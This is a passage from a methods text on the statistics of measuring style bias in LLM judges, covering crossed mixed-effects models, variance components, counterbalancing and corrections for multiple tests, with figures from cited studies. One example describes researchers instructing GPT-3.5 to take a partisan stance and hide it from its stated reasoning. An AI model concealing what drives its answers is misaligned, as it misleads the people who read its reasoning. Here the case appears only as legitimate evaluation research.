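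Zarei and colleagues checked whether verdicts reversed more often when the two summaries were closer, and found almost no link. Pairs whose verdict reversed had an average text similarity of 0.876, against 0.868 for the rest. This is weak evidence against closeness as the explanation, because nearly all the summaries were very similar, and two texts can use similar words but differ in quality.

The gap between the two studies is therefore probably due partly to how close the paired answers were and partly to the age of the judges. Running the 2026 judges on the same summaries would show how much each contributes. Until someone does, low position bias on ordinary questions isn't a good reason to skip the swap in a study of style, especially one that asks the judge to choose between a plain and a styled version of the same answer. The two versions have the same content, so they are about as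 close as a pair can be.

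## Crossing many items with many judges

A study with one judge shows how style affects that judge. To estimate the effect on LLM judges or people in general, a researcher needs several judges as well as many items. In a *crossed design*, every judge sees every item, ideally in both versions. Verdicts on the same item are then correlated, because the targeted answer wins more often on some items whoever the judge is, and so are verdicts from the same judge, because some judges favor the targeted answer more often than others do. A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that accounts for both correlations.

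### Building the model

As before, a verdict counts as 1 for the targeted answer and 0 for the other. Let *x* be +½ for the styled version and −½ for the plain one. The simplest model is

verdict = *μ* + *βx* + *e*

Here *μ* is the overall share of verdicts for the targeted answer, *β* is the average effect of style (the net shift), and *e* is random variation from run to run.

The next terms are baselines. Some targeted answers are better than others (*a*), some judges pick the targeted answer more often (*b*), and a particular judge may like a particular answer (*c*). The last terms allow the effect of style to vary. It may be larger on some items (*u*), for some judges (*v*) and for some combinations of the two (*w*). For judge *j* and item *i*, the full model is

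verdict = *μ* + *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *cᵢⱼ* + (*β* + *uᵢ* + *vⱼ* + *wᵢⱼ*)*x* + *e*

The terms *μ* and *β* are *fixed effects*, single numbers that apply to the whole study. The baselines and the varying style effects are *random effects*. The analyst treats the items and judges as samples from larger populations and estimates the variance of each random effect, called a *variance component*.

Subtracting the plain verdict from the styled one removes *μ* and all three baselines. Only the style effects and the run noise remain. If a study has *I* items, *J* judges and *R* runs of each version, the variance of the average shift is

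*σᵤ*²/*I* + *σᵥ*²/*J* + *σ_w*²/(*IJ*) + 2*σₑ*²/(*IJR*)

More items reduce the first term and more judges reduce the second. Either reduces the last two, while extra runs reduce only the last.

In the 400-item example, style moved the single judge's chance of picking the targeted answer by about 25 points on a typical item. With only one judge, we can't tell how much of that movement other judges would share. Suppose we add more judges and find that item effects (*u*) have a standard deviation of 15 points and particular judges' reactions to particular items (*w*) have a standard deviation of 20 points. Together these make 25 points, because 15² + 20² = 25². Suppose also that the average effect of style varies between judges with a standard deviation of 4 points. The run term 2*σₑ*² equals the average repeat disagreement, which is 5.5%, or 550 in squared percentage points.

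With four judges, the second term is then 16/4 = 4, and the standard error can't fall below √4 = 2 points no matter how many items the study has. The table gives the standard error in percentage points with one run per version. The third column leaves out the judge term, so it applies only to the judges in the study.

| Judges | Items | Standard error, these judges | Standard error, judges in general |
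|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 100 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 400 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

To estimate the effect for judges in general, sixteen judges with 100 items are as informative as four judges with 4,000 items, with a tenth as many verdicts. Extra runs help very little. With four judges and 400 items, a second run of each version lowers the standard error from 2.27 to 2.23.

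A spread of 4 points between judges is realistic. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with extra text, five LLM judges from 2026 picked it 10 to 19 percentage points less often. The standard deviation of this effect across judges was about 4 points. For emotional wording on the better answer, the standard deviation was about 9 points.

### Why missing terms make intervals too narrow

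A common shortcut is to include the baselines but leave out the varying style effects. The model then treats differences in how judges react to style as run noise that averages out with more items. Suppose style has no effect on the average judge, and four judges each see 400 items. Leaving out the judges' varying style effects gives a standard error of 1.1 when the true one is 2.3, so the analyst finds a "significant" effect about 35% of the time instead of 5%. With 4,000 items, this rises to about 74%, because the extra items shrink the reported interval while the real uncertainty hardly changes.

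Psychologists have known of this problem for decades. Memory experiments, for example, use a sample of people and a sample of words, but many researchers averaged over the words and analyzed only the people. In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark argued that their results might not hold for other words. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) and found that the false positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny suggest in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017) that this problem causes many failures to replicate psychological experiments.

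Varying baselines alone don't solve the problem. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, restates a guideline that he and three colleagues had published the same year. Applied to style edits, it means that if each judge sees both versions, the model needs a style effect that varies by judge. If each item appears in both versions, it also needs one that varies by item. In lme4, a widely used package for the programming language R, the formula is

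`verdict ~ style + (style | item) + (style | judge) + (1 | item:judge)`

`(style | judge)` gives each judge its own baseline and its own style effect. The last term gives each combination of judge and item its own baseline. A single verdict per version can't separate *w* from run noise, so separating them requires repeated runs. The interval for the net shift includes both with or without repeated runs.

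Such models sometimes fail to converge, meaning the software can't find a stable solution. When this happened, *Information Structure and Word Order Canonicity in the Comprehension of Spanish Texts*, an eye-tracking study, dropped the correlations between baselines and effects but kept the varying effects. This is safer than dropping the varying effects, at least for those that the data show to be substantial.

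### Judges as a sample or as a fixed panel

A company that will use one particular judge only needs to know how style affects that judge. Similarly, a study that compares three named models only needs the effect on those three. In both cases, the analyst can treat the judges as fixed, drop the *σᵥ*²/*J* term and report each judge's shift separately. The items are still a sample, so the item terms stay.

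Treating judges as random makes sense when readers will apply the result to judges outside the study, but it requires a reasonable number of judges. Four are too few to estimate the spread among judges in general with much precision. If their average shifts have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 2 to 15 points. The interval for the net shift must allow for this uncertainty. Judd and colleagues use a standard approximation that, with four judges and 400 items, replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with about 2.8. For a net shift of 5 points, the interval is then roughly −1.5 to +11.5 for judges in general, but +2.9 to +7.1 for the four judges in the study. We can therefore conclude that style moved these four judges, but not whether it would move a typical one.

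With few judges, a simple analysis works nearly as well as a full model. The analyst averages each judge's shifts over the items and treats those averages as the data. For the five judges that saw padded answers, the mean shift is −14 points, with an interval from about −19 to −9. Because all five judges saw the same items, the interval leaves out the uncertainty about the items, but that uncertainty is small with 500 items.

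Neither calculation corrects for the way researchers choose judges. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, five of the eight models that return probabilities come from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. Models from one family probably resemble one another more than independently developed models do, so the effective number of judges is smaller than eight.

### Variation in verdicts and variation in shifts

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of variance components in LLM judging. In one experiment, three judges decided whether responses to 141 prompts about hazards such as violent crime were safe. Each judge rated every response eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, which produced 50,760 verdicts for about $12.

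Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for 4%. Messing also simulated an analyst who uses one judge, one wording and one temperature and calculates an ordinary 95% interval. The interval contained the true value 42% of the time with few items and 7% with many. Adding three wordings to both the study and the statistical model raised coverage to around 55%, and adding three judges raised it to about 85%.

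In another experiment, three judges assessed the political leaning of 150 items. The item-by-judge component accounted for 13% of the variance when judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, and 30% when they chose between two responses. Using one judge instead of three raised the variance of the estimate by 23% for ratings and by 101% for choices. Messing describes the 101% increase as a rough doubling of uncertainty, but doubling the variance makes an interval only about 42% wider.

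These are components of the verdicts themselves, so they correspond to the baselines *b* and *c* in the model above. Those terms cancel when each judge gets both versions. For example, a judge that calls nearly everything safe does so for both the plain and the styled version. A researcher therefore can't use Messing's figures to work out how many judges a study of style needs, because that number depends on *v* and *w*. The warning about narrow intervals still applies, because adding items doesn't reduce *σᵥ*²/*J* either.

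The baselines that cancel can be very large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, and most of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays. On the Brazilian exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, the harshest judge's scores were on average 219 points lower than the most lenient judge's. With both sets of scores on a comparable scale, harshness varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as among trained human raters. Yet all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56.

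A judge's harshness cancels out of the comparison between plain and styled versions only if the judge stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and average scores differed in every pair, by up to 133 points. A model update between the plain and styled runs could therefore look like a large effect of style, so the two versions should alternate. Alternating also leaves complete pairs to analyze if a judge becomes unavailable partway through a study, as one of the 12 did.

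Lukassen and colleagues measured how much different sources of variation contributed to shifts in probability, using the eight models that return probabilities. The choice of cue, such as a fake citation or an emotional tone, explained 25% of the variance in how far the probabilities moved. The effect of a given cue also varied between items, which explained 8%, and between models, which explained 6%. A model's general tendency to move toward or away from any cue explained 1.4%. More than half of the variance remained unexplained.

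Differences between the models account for only 7.4% of the variation in single shifts, but they can account for almost all of the uncertainty about the average shift when a study has far fewer models than items. Suppose a study tests one cue with eight such models on 400 items. Averaging divides each component of the variance by its count, so differences between the models make up about 96% of the variance of the average shift. This assumes that the unexplained part is independent from one verdict to the next, which is only roughly true.

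### Which verdicts flip

The same researchers fitted a *logistic* mixed model to 100,668 verdicts to estimate the odds that a verdict would flip. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The model included the judge's original confidence, whether its verdict had been correct, the relative length of the two answers, the cue, the judge and a baseline for each item.

Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip (a factor of 0.47, interval 0.45 to 0.48). If a verdict given with 60% confidence has a 20% chance of flipping, a similar verdict given with 70% confidence has about a 10% chance, and one given with 90% confidence has a 2% to 3% chance. Researchers therefore need to know how confident the judges were initially to compare flip rates across studies.

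At equal confidence, the odds of a flip were 18 times as high with emotional wording as with a neutral note about an assistant's identity. Compared with the same note, they were nearly 7 times as high with fake citations on the better answer and almost 5 times as high with claims about majority opinion. The figure for emotional wording partly reflects the choice of questions, because the researchers tested it on mathematics and science questions and the neutral note on general ones. Correct verdicts also flipped more often than wrong ones, but this is largely a result of the design, since most cues could only pull a judge away from the right answer.

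The model treats the eight judges as fixed and assumes that each cue multiplies the odds of a flip by the same factor for all of them. But claims about majority opinion changed 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for Clef and only 3 for Solar Decide. By the reasoning behind Barr's guideline, the intervals for the cues are probably too narrow for new judges. The model's outcome also includes chance flips. Solar Decide's odds of a flip were three times those of the reference judge, but it also changed almost one verdict in ten when it received the same prompt again.

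Largely the same prompts flipped the verdicts of the eight models that return probabilities and the five LLM judges from 2026. In a separate statistical model, the effects of individual prompts on the two kinds of judge correlated at 0.95. When a judge of one kind changed its verdict on a prompt, a judge of the other kind also changed its verdict 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. For emotional wording, the figures were 75% and 12%.

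Those rewrites may have changed more than the tone, or the items may be difficult for any model. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgments of the same items could settle this. In either case, extra judges can't replace extra items. If a few faulty rewrites change nearly every judge's verdict, a larger panel will measure their effect more precisely, but that effect will be no more representative of style.

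### Percentage points or log-odds

The variance formula uses percentage points, which makes it a *linear probability model*. A logistic model uses log-odds, and the effect of style can be constant across items in one model but vary in the other. Suppose an edit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of picking the targeted answer on every item. An answer that won 50% of the time now wins 62%, one that won 80% wins 87%, and one that won 95% wins 97%. The effect is the same for every item in the logistic model but ranges from 2 to 12 percentage points in the linear model.

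Shares of variance also depend on the scale. In Messing's safety experiment, where 94% of verdicts were "safe", the item-by-judge share was 44% in the linear model and 87% in the logistic one. The components ranked in the same order in both models, but Messing warns against treating either percentage as a property of the judges.

As with position bias, percentage points suit the main result, and log-odds suit comparisons between judges with different baselines. The logistic model is also more useful when many shares are close to 0% or 100%. To convert its results to percentage points, an analyst can predict the share for every judge and item in both versions and average the differences.

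### A Bayesian version for small panels

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recommends a Bayesian form of these statistical models. Its researchers describe the approach in detail in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each quantity, and uses the data to update it, giving a range of values with their probabilities. The institute's shorter account, *LLM judges on trial*, gives noisy or limited data as the main reason for using a Bayesian analysis.

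With few judges, an ordinary mixed model can estimate the spread between them as exactly zero, which makes the interval too narrow. A Bayesian model allows for larger spreads, which widens the interval. It also uses *partial pooling*, which moves each judge's estimate toward the panel's average, and moves uncertain estimates furthest. Suppose the panel's average shift is 5 points, the standard deviation between judges is 4 points, and one judge shows a shift of 12 with a standard error of 3. The weight on that judge's own result is 4²/(4² + 3²) = 0.64, so its pooled estimate is 5 + 0.64 × (12 − 5), or about 9.5 points.

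For scores from 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues use an *ordered logistic* model, which assumes that the judge has a continuous opinion and that cut points divide it into ten scores. The gaps between cut points can differ, so moving from 9 to 10 may require a much larger improvement than moving from 5 to 6. This suits style edits better than treating all steps as equal, particularly near the top of the scale.

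One of their examples separates harshness from inconsistency. Human graders consistently gave higher scores than LLM graders, and a standard measure of agreement was below zero. After the researchers removed each grader's average tendency from the statistical model's predictions, agreement was much higher, because the graders had mostly agreed on which answers were better. All the examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real judges behave.

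The models in the paper describe graders' baselines and their preferences for particular LLMs. A study of style would add a style effect that varies by judge. With only four judges, the choice of prior can change the answer, so it is worth repeating the analysis with a wider and a narrower prior.

### Rotating judges across items

Crossing every judge with every item multiplies the number of verdicts needed by the number of judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme that needs fewer verdicts, for benchmarks that score a model's answers. The judges take turns. With five judges, the first judge scores the first answer, the second scores the second, and the sixth answer goes back to the first judge. Each judge scores the same number of answers, so differences in harshness cancel exactly in the average, provided that the panel includes every judge of interest.

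The researchers tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Three models each answered every question ten times, and five judges scored all the answers, which gave 12,000 scores. They then drew smaller samples from these data. With five scores per question, having the judges take turns gave 30% to 35% less variance than choosing a judge at random for each answer. It also worked better than having all five judges score a single answer, because it covered five answers for the same money.

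In a study of style, both versions of an item must go to the same judge. In the CyclicJudge data, Llama 3.3 gave its own answers an average score of 8.7, while GPT-5.2 gave them 6.9. If Llama judged the styled versions of these answers and GPT-5.2 judged the plain ones, style would seem to add 1.8 points even if it had no effect. Rotating the judges in a balanced way would cancel such differences in the average, but they would still add noise, and a mistake in the balance would bias the result.

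The solution is to rotate judges over pairs of versions. The first judge gets both versions of the first item, the second judge gets both versions of the second, and so on. In the earlier example, four judges each saw all 400 items, which made 1,600 paired comparisons, and the standard error for those four judges was 1.1 points. Spreading the same number of comparisons over 1,600 different items lowers it to 0.9. The standard error for judges in general falls only from 2.3 to 2.2, because rotation doesn't increase the number of judges.

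If rotation leaves each item with only one judge, it is impossible to tell whether a large shift came from the item or from that judge's reaction to it. A practical compromise is to give all the judges a shared subset of items, which is enough to estimate the components, and to rotate the judges over the rest.

### People as judges

People can't judge a second version of an argument afresh, so researchers rotate the versions across readers. Each reader sees every item once, some plain and some styled, and other readers see the same items with the versions swapped. Judd and colleagues call this a *counterbalanced* design.

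With three versions, such as a plain one, a neutral rewrite and a styled one, the rotation forms a *Latin square*, a grid in which each version appears once in every row and column. In this hypothetical example, three groups of readers judge three sets of items. Each figure is the share of verdicts for the targeted answer.

| | Item set A | Item set B | Item set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | plain, 50% | neutral, 62% | styled, 45% |
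| **Group 2** | neutral, 58% | styled, 71% | plain, 46% |
| **Group 3** | styled, 49% | plain, 54% | neutral, 36% |

Averaging each version over the whole grid gives 50% for plain, 52% for neutral and 55% for styled. Each version appears once in every group and once with every set, so differences between groups and between sets cancel. The styled version gains 5 points over the plain one, and 3 of those remain after subtracting the effect of rewriting alone. In group 1 alone, the styled items score lower than the plain ones, 45% against 50%, because the styled items come from set C, which has weaker targeted answers than set A, where the plain items come from.

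The calculation assumes that no group especially favors one set. If Group 2 included several experts on set B's topics, their verdicts would look like an effect of style. Assigning readers to groups at random, with many readers in each, makes a large imbalance unlikely. Readers should also see the items in random order, since a florid argument may change how they read the plain one after it.

Rotation can't cancel a reader's opinion of a particular item (*c*), because no reader judges the same item twice. With two versions, the last two terms of the variance formula become

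(4*σ_c*² + *σ_w*² + 4*σₑ*²)/(*IJ*)

If *c* has a standard deviation of 30 points and the other components stay the same, the numerator rises from 950 to 5,100. A study with people would then need more than five times as many reader-item combinations to reduce this part of the variance to the same level. People's opinions do differ a lot. In data that Messing reanalyzed, nine people judged which country each of 50 texts favored, and their agreement was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

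Experiments of this kind with human readers are common in psycholinguistics. *Sarcasm and emoticons*, an older study, had participants rate short scenarios with or without a textual device. Each participant saw both kinds, and each scenario appeared in both forms. The study first used a model in which the device's effect varied by participant and by scenario, but the model failed to converge.

The recent detective-story study can't show whether rhetoric sways some people more than others, because each participant judged only one debate. Participants could instead have judged one debate from each of the four stories. Putting the rhetoric on the accusing side in two of those debates and on the opposing side in the other two would have cancelled each person's general leaning toward one side.

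If the effect of rhetoric varies between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, a study with only four stories has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many people take part. Judd and colleagues describe a design that adds items without giving each person more to read, by dividing participants into small groups and giving each group its own items. In their example, 32 participants and 32 items are split into eight groups, and each person responds to only four items.

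## Testing many stylistic changes at once

Studies of style usually test many edits at once, such as jargon, flattery, extra length and fake citations. If a researcher tests twenty edits that have no effect on the judge, at the usual 5% significance threshold, each test has a 95% chance of finding no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty find no effect is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

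### Two error rates and three corrections

A *family* is a set of tests that a researcher interprets together. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability that at least one finding in the family is false. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of findings that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no findings. A study with five false findings out of 100 contains a family-wise error, but its share of false findings is only 5%.

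Three common corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest:

- *Bonferroni* divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every test. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%.
- *Holm* gives the same guarantee with a threshold that loosens. With ten tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first failure.
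- *Benjamini–Hochberg* limits the false discovery rate. With ten tests, the threshold for the *k*th smallest p-value is *k* × 0.05/10. The procedure finds the largest p-value that meets its own threshold and accepts it together with all the smaller ones.

Here is how they treat ten hypothetical edits:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
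| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0125 to 0.05 | 0.035 to 0.05 |

Without correction, six edits are significant. Bonferroni and Holm each keep two, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four.

Holm's correction detects every effect that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, with the same guarantee against false alarms. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) told GPT-3.5 to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican and to hide this from its reasoning. Their seven comparisons gave p-values of 0.00005, 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.065, 0.302 and 0.453. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/7, or 0.0071, so they reported three effects. Holm's threshold for the fourth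 p-value is 0.05/4, or 0.0125, so it would have added a fourth effect.

Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when a single false claim would have serious consequences, for example when a developer will withdraw a judge because of it. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first screening, after which the researcher retests the edits that had significant effects.

### What counts as one family

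A study with 20 edits, five judges and three measures, such as net shift, average score and probability, has 300 possible tests. If nothing has any effect, about 15 will be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction over all 300 would require a p-value below 0.00017.

The family should contain every test that could have produced the claim. If the claim is that one named judge resists all 20 edits, the family is that judge's 20 tests. If the researcher plans to highlight whichever combination of edit and judge stands out, the family is all 100 combinations. If the researcher chooses one main measure in advance, the family doesn't include tests on the other two measures.

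The choice of correction, and of which comparisons to group under it, can change which results count as significant. *Judging the Judges* made 20 comparisons to test whether debiasing methods, such as asking in both orders, brought five judges closer to human verdicts. Five comparisons had p-values below 0.05 (two below 0.0001, then 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.011). Holm's correction keeps three as significant when applied to all 20 comparisons, while Benjamini–Hochberg would keep all five. Holm would also keep all five if each judge's four comparisons were treated as a separate family.

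The result of Benjamini–Hochberg also depends on which other edits are in the family. If the researcher adds ten edits with very large effects to the ten in the table, the p-value of 0.04 moves from sixth place out of ten to sixteenth out of twenty. Its threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.04, and all six of the original edits with p-values below 0.05 become findings. If the ten extra edits instead have no effect and high p-values, only two of the original edits remain findings. A researcher should therefore fix the list of edits before seeing any results, and shouldn't pad it with edits already known to have large effects.

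### Edits that share a plain version

The 64% figure assumes that the tests are independent, but a battery usually compares every edit with the same plain verdicts. If the judge, by chance, picked the targeted answer less often than usual in its plain runs, every edit will seem to help.

This correlation is one half when no edit has an effect and the judge's runs are independent. Let *X* be the verdict on an unedited item and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ the verdicts on two edited versions, each with run-to-run variance *v*. The differences *Y*₁ − *X* and *Y*₂ − *X* each have variance 2*v*, and the shared *X* gives them a covariance of *v*, so their correlation is *v*/(2*v*). It can be higher if several edits tend to flip the verdict on the same borderline items.

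With a correlation of one half between tests, the chance of at least one false alarm among twenty edits is about 42%, compared with 64% for independent tests. The average number of false alarms is still one, so when any occur, there are 2.4 on average instead of 1.6. Several edits with effects in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Repeating the plain version improves every comparison, and averaging two plain runs lowers the correlation to one third.

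Bonferroni and Holm remain valid whatever the correlation, but they can be stricter than necessary. The *maximum-statistic method* uses the data to find the right threshold:

1. For each item, collect the verdicts on the plain version and on all the edited ones.
2. Within each item, randomly shuffle which verdict belongs to which version.
3. Recalculate every edit's shift, divide it by its standard error, and record only the largest result, ignoring its sign.
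4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The threshold for every edit is the value that only 5% of these maximums exceed.

Shuffling within items preserves each item's difficulty and keeps its verdicts together, so the threshold accounts for the correlation between edits. For twenty edits with a correlation of one half, the threshold is about 2.9 standard errors, compared with 3.0 for Bonferroni, which is a small gain for the extra work. The gain is much larger for near-duplicate edits. If the shifts from all twenty edits always rose and fell together, the threshold would be only the ordinary 1.96.

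The shuffle assumes that no edit has an effect. If one edit flips many verdicts, shuffling spreads those flips over the other versions and distorts the threshold for the milder edits. Resampling whole items with replacement avoids this. For each sample, the researcher measures how far each edit's shift is from its value in the full data and records the largest difference.

The number of shuffles also limits how small a p-value can be. Lukassen and colleagues count the real result as one of the possible shuffles, so their 10,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.0001. With 1,000 shuffles the limit would be 0.001, so no edit in a battery of 100 could fall below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0005.

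### Partial pooling across edits

A hierarchical model instead treats the effects of the edits as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate toward the average, using the same weights as partial pooling across judges. Suppose ten edits have an average shift of 1 point, the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The weight on each edit's own result is then one half, so an edit with an observed shift of 6 points gets a pooled estimate of 3.5, with an interval from about 0.7 to 6.3.

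The largest of many estimates is usually too large. Pooling corrects for this, while correcting the p-values leaves the estimates unchanged. Pooling also makes better use of small effects, since the researcher doesn't have to sort edits into those that work and those that don't. But it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, and it assumes the edits are similar enough to analyze together. If the model assumes that effects follow a bell curve, one very powerful edit can widen the curve so much that the model hardly adjusts the estimates for weak edits.

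Pooling matters most when true effects are about as small as the standard errors. In Lukassen and colleagues' data, the excess flip rates for one judge, Jev, range from 0 to 37 points across the edits tested. Pooling would lower Jev's rate for fake citations in the better answer only from 29 points to about 28. A corrected test is better for deciding whether a single edit has an effect, while pooling is usually better for ranking edits or predicting how much each will matter in practice.

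### Twelve tests on fifteen judges

Lukassen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges and the eight probability-returning models from earlier sections, which they call *typed decision models*. Nine of their twelve tests reuse the edits from CALM, and the other three are new. They gave every judge 13,251 edited prompts once and the 972 originals twice, so they could measure disagreement between a judge's two answers to the same prompt.

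They then tested for significance with the within-item permutation test and used Benjamini–Hochberg to keep the false discovery rate at 5%. They treated the typed decision models, the LLM judges, and the comparisons between judges as three separate families. Leaving out one test to which the permutation method doesn't apply, there were 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, and 81 were significant. With so many significant results, Benjamini–Hochberg hardly corrects anything, because the 81st-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.046, compared with 0.05 without correction.

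Nearly every result was significant because most of these models almost never change a verdict when a prompt is repeated, so a few flips are enough to rule out chance. The researchers therefore also require the whole 95% interval for the excess flip rate to lie above 5 percentage points before they call an effect a bias. Of the 88 combinations, 43 meet this requirement. With a limit of 2 points, 65 would meet it, and with a limit of 10 points, 30 would. If the interval contains 5, they call the result unclear, as in seven of the twelve tests for Solar Decide, whose frequent chance flips make its intervals wide.

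The 5-point rule doesn't correct for multiple tests, but few effects should pass it by mistake. A true effect of exactly 5 points has about a 2.5% chance of passing, so even if all 88 true effects were exactly 5 points, only about two would pass. Most true effects that don't deserve the label are smaller, so they are less likely to pass.

The table shows how many judges had a bias by this rule:

| Test | Typed decision models (of 8) | LLM judges from 2026 (of 5) | LLM judges from 2024 (of 2) |
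|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Answers in reverse order | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Padding on the better answer | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse answer | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
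| Note about an assistant's identity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant note about food | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral note | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the test with broken reasoning the verdict should change, so the bias is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

Each typed decision model was biased in three to eight tests, and each 2026 LLM judge in three to five. Emotional tone had the largest effect on most judges, with an excess of 24 to 39 points for the typed decision models and 29 to 38 for the 2026 LLM judges. The judges may have been responding partly to clarity. The two answers in each pair already differed mainly in clarity and coherence, and an angry or fearful rewrite by GPT-4-Turbo can affect both.

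None of these corrections can show what caused a flip. One CALM test adds a sentence saying that an assistant is, for example, female, Muslim or a refugee, and Lukassen and colleagues added a neutral version that says "software engineer". The typical typed decision model had an excess of 3 points for the identity notes and 4 for the neutral one, and the six identities didn't differ from each other. Seven of the eight models had a significant excess for identity notes, but that excess seems to come from adding any note at all. Kev, the only model above the 5-point limit, had an excess of 9 points for identity notes and 5 for the neutral one. A stricter threshold can't reveal this because the flips are real, and only a control can show their cause.

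The placement of the cue matters just as much. The table gives the typical judge's accuracy before the edit and with the cue on each answer:

| Cue and kind of judge | Before | On the worse answer | On the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation, typed decision models | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| Fake citation, 2026 LLM judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone, typed decision models | 99% | 100% | 42% |
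| Emotional tone, 2026 LLM judges | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Padding, typed decision models | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Padding, 2026 LLM judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |

Most of these judges penalize the cue. If a battery put every cue on the worse answer, emotional tone would appear harmless and fake citations would appear to make judges more accurate. For the typical typed decision model, fake citations changed accuracy by +15 points when placed on the worse answer and −25 when placed on the better one. The earlier formula for two placements converts these figures into an attraction of −20 points and a general accuracy loss of 5 points. The formula fails for emotional tone because accuracy was already near 100% and could hardly rise.

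Of the fifteen judges, only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the answer with the invented citation. Penalizing invented citations may be sensible, since some were implausible. One, for example, cited Nelson Mandela on a question about birds leaving the nest. Lukassen and colleagues say that settling this would require a test with real citations.

### Searching for effects nobody has proposed

Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model choose what to test. They studied seven models that decided whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. The models assessed one application at a time instead of comparing two answers, but the same statistics apply to style edits.

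For each task, OpenAI's o3 read 30 applications and proposed features that might sway the decision. For each feature, another model wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. A third model checked whether anything else had changed, and the researchers dropped the 235 of 556 proposed features that failed. All three features about resume length or wordiness failed because the shorter versions also lost achievements and job details. Each feature had its own two versions, so the tests didn't share a plain version.

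The researchers tested the remaining features on the model and applied McNemar's test to its decisions. Because they were looking for hidden influences, they also dropped any feature that the model gave as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. They tested between 30 and 190 features per model, so the Bonferroni threshold ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0016.

Two of the 52 effects the researchers found this way were for formal wording, which raised loan approvals by 3.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points for Gemma 3 27B, two open models from Google. In one pair, the version with the phrase "pretty good about handling my money" was rejected and the version with "diligently managing my finances" was approved. The researchers repeated the whole search five times with the smaller model and found the effect of formal wording in four of those runs.

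The Bonferroni correction was applied separately to each of the 21 combinations of model and task. Each combination has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about one of the 52 effects should be due to chance. The search often produced the same feature more than once, so the 52 effects are not all separate discoveries. The hiring task, for example, had six versions of gender, some changing pronouns and others first names.

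### Stopping early without more false alarms

Testing every feature on every application would have been expensive, so the researchers began with 200 applications and added more in four to six stages. Checking for significance at each stage raises the false alarm rate, from 5% with a single check to about 14% with five equally spaced checks at the 5% level.

The study used a method from clinical trials called O'Brien–Fleming, which sets a very high bar for early results so that checking them adds very little to the false alarm rate. When a share *t* of the data is in, the effect, measured in standard errors, must exceed the final threshold divided by √*t*. For a family of 100 features, the threshold is about 7.0 standard errors after a quarter of the data, 4.9 after half, and 3.5 at the end.

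They also dropped a feature once its chance of ever becoming significant fell below 1%. This can't create false positives as long as the dropped features still count as part of the family of tests. Together, the two stopping rules reduced the cost from about $7,500 to $5,000. The same approach would suit a large set of style edits, many of which are likely to have little effect.

### Intervals that contradict the test

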